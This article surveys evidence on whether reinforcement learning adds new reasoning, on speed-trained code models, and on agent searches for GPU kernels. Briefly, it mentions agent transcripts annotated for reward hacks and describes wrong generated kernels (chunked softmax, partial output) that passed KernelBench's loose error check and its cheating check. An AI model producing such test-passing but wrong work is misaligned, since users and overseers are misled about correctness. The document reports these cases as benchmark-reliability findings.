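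On five kinds of mathematics task made harder than or different from those in training, the share of problems the model solved in at least a fifth of its attempts rose from 14.9% before GRPO to 22.7% after. The share it solved in at least four fifths of its attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. This is good evidence of greater reliability, which was not in dispute. However, a problem whose success rate rose from 1% to 50% would look newly solved at τ = 0.2, so Cover@τ at such thresholds cannot distinguish new solutions from better odds.

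The objection that an untrained model can reach correct answers by guessing is sound for short numerical answers but weak for code. Even in mathematics, guessing doesn't explain every correct answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the untrained model's rarest successes on one set of school problems and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems.

Timing error can also let a program pass a speed test by luck. Suppose a correct program's true rank among human solutions is 55%, just short of the p50 threshold, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The program would pass about 5% of the time. If a model wrote 20 such programs, the chance that at least one passed would be over 60%. A large-k comparison of speed should therefore time the passing programs again before counting them.

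### How training loses rare solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost problems. When a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer before training has ever rewarded it.

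In three training runs on competition mathematics, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop no larger than the usual variation between runs. In a modified version of the training, Zhou had the untrained model attempt each problem eight times. If all eight attempts failed, the training did not use the reward for that problem and instead kept the model close to its original behaviour on it. With this change, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

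The remedy has better support than the explanation. Zhou reports that ordinary GRPO lost 654 problems that the untrained model rarely solved, but another table lists only 201 losses across all difficulties, so the two figures can't be counts from the same set. In a single run, leaving the risky problems out of training also gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, so part of the remedy's benefit may come from not training on them.

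### Adding solutions from outside

When a model never solves a problem, the first correct solution has to come from elsewhere. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) took it from a teacher. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem, then chose ten problems that it could barely solve and ten just out of reach. They trained the model to imitate the teacher's solutions to these and continued with GRPO. They ran this cycle three times.

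Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The trained model solved the problem in 226 of them. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models also failed in 38 cases that they had solved before. Some of the 226 are probably luck, since the untrained models would have solved a few of them with another 256 attempts.

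The result fits the view of Yue and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests, because the teacher supplied outside solutions. The experiment compares the full method with the untrained model and with ordinary RLVR, so it doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

The curves commonly cross, but ordinary RLVR did not always narrow coverage in these tests. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, from 12.2% to 36.7%, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

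### Getting more out of the untrained model

If training only improves the odds, a better way of sampling from the untrained model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

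Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which favours probable tokens one step at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the last two begin with the same word. Power sampling picks the first answer 61% of the time. Sampling at the matching low temperature picks it only 16% of the time, because the word that begins the other two answers has a combined probability of 60% and is usually chosen at the first step.

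Computing the powers for every possible answer is impossible, so the sampler approximates them. It writes part of an answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and keeps or rejects each new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new text. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the gain did not require new solutions. However, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems, and a method that favours probable text would favour memorised answers. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark of Chen and colleagues, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.9% to 62.2%, compared with 56.1% after GRPO. But that GRPO training used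 only mathematics, so the result is little evidence about training on code.

Power sampling, which makes a model's probable answers more probable, did much less in a later test on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to two Qwen3 models on AIME problems and found no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

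They then looked for the token choices that produced the gain from training. At each step, the trained and untrained models were given the same text. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the untrained model sampled the next token as usual. If they disagreed, the trained model's most likely token was used. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, most of them ordinary words, yet this hybrid reached 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain from training. Starting each answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, accounted for about a third of the gain by itself. Fixed rules that inserted "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, made the untrained model worse.

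With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of problems, the untrained model 61.6% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the untrained model could still be due to chance. The result suggests that training can teach useful decisions while reducing variety, so similar scores at k = 256 don't mean that training taught nothing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that the trained model has reasoning the untrained one lacks. A program's speed may also depend on a few early decisions, such as the choice of data structure, and the same swap could test for both effects in a model trained for speed.

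### Evidence from models trained for speed

Chambon and colleagues reported pass@10 as well as pass@1. The table gives pass@10 in per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B on their 302 test problems.

| Training | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 65.1 | 41.1 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| Better tests, reward for correctness only | 67.6 | 47.2 | 28.2 | 9.6 |
| Reward for ranking in the fastest 30% | 67.8 | 56.1 | 42.7 | 18.6 |

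The first column hardly changes, so most of the gain at p50 comes from faster programs for problems the model could already solve. Of the 15 points gained at p50, about 6 come from better tests and about 9 from the speed reward.

If the speed reward had only turned the best of ten programs into the usual one, pass@1 would have risen and pass@10 would have stayed the same. Chambon and colleagues therefore read the rise in pass@10 as a sign that the model learned new ways to optimise. The rise rules out that simplest explanation, but as the invented curves show, ten attempts are too few to rule out that training only raised the odds of programs the model could already write. A fast program that the standard model writes once in 50 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of ten.

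On LiveCodeBench, the researchers gave each model 20 attempts per problem and compared the fastest correct program from each. The two versions of CWM 32B trained to rank among the fastest 30% and 50% of human solutions beat standard RLVR in 66.3% and 68.1% of these comparisons, excluding draws. The same two versions had won more than 80% against the standard model's median program. The lead would shrink in this way if the standard model could write fast programs but rarely did. Training with improved tests but no speed reward was enough to win about 60%, so the speed reward added between 4 and 8 points. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the version trained for the fastest 50% won only 52.5%, no better than with improved tests alone.

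In all these results, the baseline is another trained model. If standard RLVR loses rare solutions, some of the apparent gain may be fast programs that the starting model could already write and that speed training preserved. Because Qwen 2.5 32B's p50 score slipped during standard RLVR, Chambon and colleagues suggest that training for correctness may make a model forget occasional efficient programs.

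The direct way to test whether training produces new solutions or only better odds would be to sample the model from before reinforcement learning, perhaps 256 times per problem, and look for programs as fast as the trained model's. For 302 problems, that is about 77,000 programs. The test would be practical, since a full training run generates around 480,000.

Kernel studies come closer to this test because they compare the same model before and after training, over many attempts. With 128 attempts per task, Kevin produced correct kernels for about 50% more tasks than QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. In sessions of up to 200 turns, CUDA Agent beat compiled PyTorch on more than three times as many tasks after training as before. With so many attempts, gaps this large are hard to explain by slightly better odds. However, the attempts were not independent, because the models were given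 the results of earlier ones, and part of the gain may come from using that feedback better. Outside performance work, a model trained by Sun and colleagues also learned to solve combined tasks that it had almost never solved before.

### What the faster programs did differently

A score can't show how a program became faster, so Chambon and colleagues compared the programs themselves. They used CWM 32B after standard RLVR and after training with a speed reward. For each of the 302 test problems, they picked each model's fastest correct program out of 20. On 51 problems at least one model had no correct program, and on another 27 the times were within 1% of each other. Of the remaining 224 pairs, the speed-trained model's program was faster in 200.

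The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, received the two programs in random order, without information about which model had written each one or how long each took to run. It first had to pick the faster program, then choose one category to explain the difference, and finally say whether the faster program had better complexity. It judged each pair ten times.

The judge picked the faster program 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. The researchers discarded the 50 pairs on which it was right fewer than three times out of ten. This filter removes pairs that the judge consistently misread, but it is lenient, because random guessing would pass it on about 95% of pairs. The researchers' manual review is stronger support for the labels, since they agreed with nearly all the judgements about complexity.

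Among the 174 classified pairs, the speed-trained model won for these reasons:

| Reason the speed-trained model's program was faster | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | 47 |
| Constant-factor changes, such as tighter loop bounds | 34 |
| Refinement of the same algorithm | 6 |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6 |
| Better data structure | 2 |
| Different algorithm | 1 |

Judged separately, 13% of the pairs were wins with better complexity. For example, a program that looks for two numbers with a given sum could store the numbers in a hash table and look up each one's partner instead of checking every pair of numbers. For a list of 100,000 numbers, this takes about 100,000 steps instead of about 5 billion.

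The fastest human solutions beat the same standard model with better complexity in 22% of classified pairs. This comparison favors the humans, because the human program is the best of all the correct submissions available for a problem, while the model had 20 attempts. Compared directly with the speed-trained model, the human solutions were faster on 153 of 227 problems. They won with better complexity in 16% of classified pairs, and the speed-trained model did so in 7%. The judge was less reliable here because the times were closer, and it picked the faster program only 59% of the time.

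Because 50 of the 224 pairs are unclassified, the share of pairs in which the speed-trained model found better complexity could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the 50 did, to about a third, if all of them did. Chambon and colleagues expect the unclassified pairs to contain more of the interesting changes, since faster input is easy to spot, which is plausible but untested. The percentages also count wins without measuring their size, so a program that saves 2% by reading its input faster counts as much as one that runs a hundred times as fast.

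### Which of these changes count as skill

Faster input and output is the clearest example of a narrow trick in the list. It accounts for nearly half of the wins, so a good part of the p50 gain may disappear outside contests.

Constant-factor changes are harder to classify. Some, such as avoiding temporary lists and stopping a loop as soon as the answer is certain, help in most software. Others may depend on the details of Python or on the limits stated in one problem. These changes would count as skill if the same model also made them in a different language or in library code, but the comparison covers neither.

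Improvements in algorithmic complexity are the most likely to reflect skill, because finding them requires understanding the problem. On hard problems, the speed-trained model found solutions with better complexity than the standard RLVR model's in 25% of cases, about twice the rate across all problems, so these improvements are not confined to easy problems with obvious solutions.

Even these wins may not be new solutions, because the standard model may also be able to write the better algorithm, but only rarely. If it does so in 5% of its attempts, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 won't include the algorithm, and at 1% the chance is 82%. The model may also have seen some of the better algorithms in training, since CWM's earlier training included other models' programs for problems from this collection, and the human solutions are public. Repeating the comparison on problems published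 after the model's training data was collected would test this second explanation.

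## Leaderboards and real workloads

A model that writes a fast program in only one of 50 attempts can still be useful if a search samples it enough times and keeps the best result. Several teams now produce GPU kernels this way with general models, and their leaderboard results show what search can do without further training. Whether a faster kernel matters in practice depends on its share of the program's running time.

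### A search that led three leaderboards

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a search system built at Amazon for SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA benchmark that scores kernels against the hardware limit. The system's agents all run Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model. On 11 November 2026, the system's kernels ranked first on three of the benchmark's four leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Problems | Mean score | Speedup over the benchmark's baseline |
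|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (L1) | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04× |
| Fused operations (L2) | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62× |
| Low-precision formats (Quantization) | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19× |
| All three | 209 | – | 4.40× |

The speedups are geometric means, measured against an optimised PyTorch program. The median is 3.78×, so a few extreme results, such as one of 1,062×, do not explain the average. Against compiled PyTorch on Amazon's machines, the speedup was 11.2×, because compiled PyTorch ran about half as fast as the benchmark's baseline and Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's.

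The search works in a loop:

1. An agent receives an existing kernel and one direction to try, such as a different way of computing attention. It edits, compiles and times the code, and stops at its first correct kernel.
2. If the kernel passes every test, it enters an archive for that problem, along with its timings and a link to the kernel it came from.
3. A controller, also running Claude, reads the archive. It picks a kernel to build on, or asks for a new design, and writes the direction for the next agent.

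Other agents repair the harness while the search runs, and people decide which kernels to submit. The searching agents never see an official score.

The archive keeps slow kernels because some of them lead to fast ones. On one problem, the controller picked a kernel that ran at 9.71× the baseline's speed and had an agent rewrite its attention code to use newer hardware features. The first rewrite reached only 1.52×. The next agent found that the kernel was running out of registers and brought it to 7.10×. A third agent combined the new attention code with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97×. This line of kernels eventually reached 27.36×.

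### Measurement as the bottleneck

More than a thousand agent sessions ran at once, but early in the run the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, even though about five requests were waiting for each one. An agent had to reserve a GPU so that other work wouldn't affect its timing measurements. It held the reservation even while a CPU compiled the code and a command shell took 12–15 seconds to start, so adding agents would mostly have made the queue longer.

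After Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved period and made several other changes in the same restart, the number of kernels evaluated per hour rose by a factor of 3.6. They conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits how far the search can scale. This is plausible, but they have not tested it by varying the number of agents.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. It compared the researchers' controller with a conventional tree search, which uses a formula to choose the next kernel to work on. After 24 hours, the controller had the better result on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At an equal number of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. The controller did better because it got more kernels measured, while its choices were about as good as the formula's.

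On each leaderboard, 73–85% of the total rise in score came in the first 15% of the run, so faster measurement may shorten a search more than it improves the final result.

NVIDIA's site times every public submission itself, so a fault in Amazon's timing cannot explain the 4.40×. Recall of existing code is harder to rule out, because the agents could search the web and the model had trained on public code. However, a gradual climb from 6.25× to 27.36× over 270 steps does not look like recall of a finished kernel.

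The rankings are less informative than the speedups. From 25 October, people assigned more agents to problems where the system was close behind the leader. In early November the system briefly lost first place on all three leaderboards, and it regained the lead on two of them when Amazon published more of its results.

### A small benchmark with public transcripts

KernelBench-Hard tests general agents on a few difficult kernels and, like SOL-ExecBench, scores them against the hardware limit. Hugging Face's *KernelBench-Hard* page describes a version that has seven problems, runs on one type of GPU, and comes with 84 agent transcripts and notes on the reward hacks in them. According to Manifund's *KernelBench, an Independent Benchmark for AI-Automated GPU Kernel Engineering*, written by the benchmark's developer, it now has six problems and runs on three types of GPU.

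The benchmark has only six problems, so solving one more raises the success rate by about 17 percentage points. That is too coarse to separate models of similar ability. The transcripts may be more useful than the ranking, because readers can use them to check how an agent arrived at a fast kernel.

In a companion track, the task is to write a "megakernel", which does in a single launch what normally takes many separate kernels. Claude Fable 5 wrote the first genuine one, which ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference program. That speedup depends on how slow the reference was.

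### Trained specialists against general models

Qu and colleagues did not run a specially trained model in the same search as CompoundingKernel, so its success does not show that special training is unnecessary. Their comparison of recent systems includes only one trained by reinforcement learning, Kevin, which was tested on KernelBench and older chips. Dr. Kernel was compared with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, so it is also hard to tell how it ranks against current models.

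A comparison from March 2026 is more useful. It tested Kernel-Smith-235B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, alongside general models in the same search framework. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists the results on its pages *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3*, *KernelBench Level 2 (Medium)* and *KernelBench Level 3 (Hard)*. The fast_1 scores are percentages.

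| Result | Kernel-Smith (specialist) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: fast_1 | 93 | 99 | 95 | 86 |
| Level 2: average speedup | 7.77× | 5.83× | 4.78× | 3.96× |
| Level 3: fast_1 | 46 | 62 | 50 | 42 |
| Level 3: average speedup | 1.02× | 2.02× | 1.26× | 0.76× |
| All levels: fast_1 | 70 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| All levels: average speedup | 3.70× | 3.33× | 2.83× | 2.20× |

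The specialist had the highest average speedup overall, but only because of its results on Level 2, which consists of short sequences of operations. Claude beat PyTorch on more tasks and was about twice as fast on Level 3's whole networks. If the overall figures are simple averages of the three levels, the two models' fast_1 scores on Level 1 were almost equal, at 71% and 70%.

Qwen3-235B has the same number of parameters as the specialist and may be the model it was trained from. If so, the additional training raised the overall fast_1 score by 8 points and the average speedup from 2.20× to 3.70×. Those gains would include the effect of any supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The framework also shares the specialist's name, so the test conditions may have suited the specialist better than the other models.

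General models keep improving, so any such lead is short-lived. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested several models on 56 single-operation tasks from KernelBench. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, reached 30.4% after three rounds of revision. GPT-5.6 solved seven of the eight convolutions, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved none. A team that starts from a weak open model may spend much of its training catching up with newer general models.

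The best argument for a specialist model is cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt by a small specialist costs 1 cent and succeeds 5% of the time, while an attempt by a large general model costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. On average, a success costs 20 cents with the specialist and $1.25 with the general model. But if compiling and timing each attempt costs another 10 cents, a success costs $2.20 with the specialist and about $1.38 with the general model. The specialist's cheaper attempts therefore help less when measuring them is expensive.

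A specialist can also apply techniques it learned on one task to other tasks. Each CompoundingKernel search starts with an empty archive, so it does not benefit from techniques found in other searches. Reinforcement learning can store these techniques in the model's weights, where they are available on the first attempt at a new problem.

A general model is better at unfamiliar work. It can read documentation, repair a build and switch to another kernel language, and users can move to a new release without repeating any kernel training. Search with a general model currently looks like the safer choice for a company that needs a few hundred kernels for a new chip. A specialist model makes more sense for a company that needs many similar kernels and can measure them cheaply.

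The two approaches can also be combined, as when Kernel-Smith runs inside a search. The developers of frontier models use reinforcement learning on code too, so this is not a comparison between models trained with and without it.

### From a faster kernel to a faster program

A kernel's speedup applies only to the part of the program that the kernel runs. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole:

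overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / x)

Here s is the share of the original running time that the change affects, and x is the speedup of that part. Doubling the speed of a part that takes 30% of the running time gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 1.18×. A 4.40× speedup of the same part gives 1.30× overall. Even if that part took no time, the program would be only 1.43 times as fast.

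Agarwal and colleagues measured s for seven workloads on NVIDIA's A100. They separated GPU time spent on work that tuned libraries already do well, such as matrix multiplication, from time spent on work that a generated kernel might improve, such as normalisation and table lookups. The rest was mostly overhead, such as copying data. The last column below shows the largest overall speedup that perfect kernels could give, calculated with Amdahl's law.

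| Workload | Already in tuned libraries (%) | Open to generated kernels (%) | Speedup if the open part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B language model, inference | 85.9 | 8.9 | 1.10× |
| 14B language model, inference | 79.8 | 16.8 | 1.20× |
| 14B language model, training | 64.4 | 16.1 | 1.19× |
| ResNet-50 (image recognition), inference | 36.8 | 46.1 | 1.86× |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0 | 55.3 | 2.24× |
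| DLRM (recommendations), inference | 37.4 | 58.2 | 2.39× |
| DLRM, training | 32.5 | 41.9 | 1.72× |

Language models have the least room for speedup, and the larger one has less than the smaller one because matrix multiplication takes up more of its running time.

To estimate realistic gains, Agarwal and colleagues multiplied the open share by the fraction of tasks on which generated kernels beat the best PyTorch baseline, and by the time those kernels typically saved. On 12 new recommendation tasks, generated kernels won five, with a median speedup of 1.552×. For DLRM inference this gives

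0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6% of running time saved

The study's results table lists savings of 1.3–2.5% for language models, but these figures are based on the success rate and speedup from the recommendation tasks. Using GPT-5.6's KernelBench results instead (22 wins on 56 tasks and a median speedup of 1.235×) gives savings of 0.7–1.3%, in line with the "roughly 1%" in the abstract.

The 8.6% averages very different outcomes. One kernel, which looks up and adds table entries, takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. Speeding it up by 1.552× would cut the total by about 13%, but without a speedup that kernel would save nothing. Five wins out of 12 are too few to predict whether it would be sped up.

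The estimates for language models also assume that nobody can improve on the tuned libraries. The evidence mostly supports this, since plain matrix multiplication was among CompoundingKernel's weakest areas too. But even a small gain there would matter, because making 80% of the running time 5% faster would save 3.8% of the total, more than all the other kernels together are likely to save.

Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into software that serves language models, and they expect smaller gains than 4.40× because that software already uses tuned kernels. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes another agent system that writes and checks kernels for inference. Profiling the workload before generating kernels would show the largest possible gain for any such project.

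### Wrong kernels that looked fast

Agarwal and colleagues also found that KernelBench had scored two wrong kernels in their own results as correct. In 16-bit arithmetic, KernelBench allows an error of about 0.01. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The results in each row must add up to 1, so each is about 0.0000025, and a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

One of the wrong kernels applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were still small enough to pass. This was the more dangerous of the two errors because the kernel's 1.741× speedup was believable, and it was the researchers' best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×, which they investigated because such a speedup was physically impossible.

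Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both kernels, as would measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output. KernelBench's check for cheating missed them because it looks for forbidden library calls, and these kernels made none.

### Changes to real GPU software

A programmer working in an existing project often has to change the kernel, the code that calls it, the Python interface and the build files together. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 such tasks, taken from changes accepted by 30 GPU projects, including Triton and TensorFlow. More than half involve at least two programming languages, and more than a quarter involve more than four files. The agent receives a description of the problem and the earlier version of the project, and its patch is evaluated with the tests from the original change.

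GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.0%, a difference of about one task. These scores mainly measure correctness, because the tasks include bug fixes and new features, and only a small subset measures the speed of patches that pass the tests. The accepted changes are public, so the models may have trained on them.

*ISO-Bench* focuses on speed, with 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. It compares each patch with an expert's, using both measured performance and a language model's judgement of whether the patch addresses the intended problem. HN Showcase, which summarises a post by one of the benchmark's authors, reports that the harness mattered more than the model. Claude Code did best on vLLM and worst on SGLang, so the ranking of harnesses differed even between two programs with the same purpose.

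Companies also report how well agents perform on in-house work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs models for users.

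Inference code is where performance engineering matters most to such a company, so the 25% figure is useful to compare with high scores on isolated kernels. It does not measure optimisation skill alone, though, because inference code also has to work correctly with the rest of a large system. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and they may give agents harder work in one area than in another.

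OpenAI's earlier report, from September, had similar limits. The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. For example, if 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

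### Why these results cannot isolate reinforcement learning

OpenAI's success rate doubled between March and October, but reinforcement learning is only one possible reason. The company could also have changed the model's pretraining data, its size, its tools or the time it gets for each task. Researchers also learn which tasks to delegate, which can raise the success rate even if the model stays the same.

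When two teams use different models, harnesses and amounts of compute to produce their kernels, their leaderboard ranks show only which combination did better. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks for code optimisation are tied to one harness, chip or programming model, so they cannot separate what each component contributes.

In CompoundingKernel, Claude's weights stayed the same throughout the search, so training during the search cannot explain the improvement from the first kernels to the last. How much Claude's earlier reinforcement learning contributed is unknown, because no copy of Claude without that training was run in the same search.

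A direct test would run identical searches with a model before and after reinforcement learning, allow the same number of timed attempts in each, and check whether the original model eventually matched the fine-tuned one.
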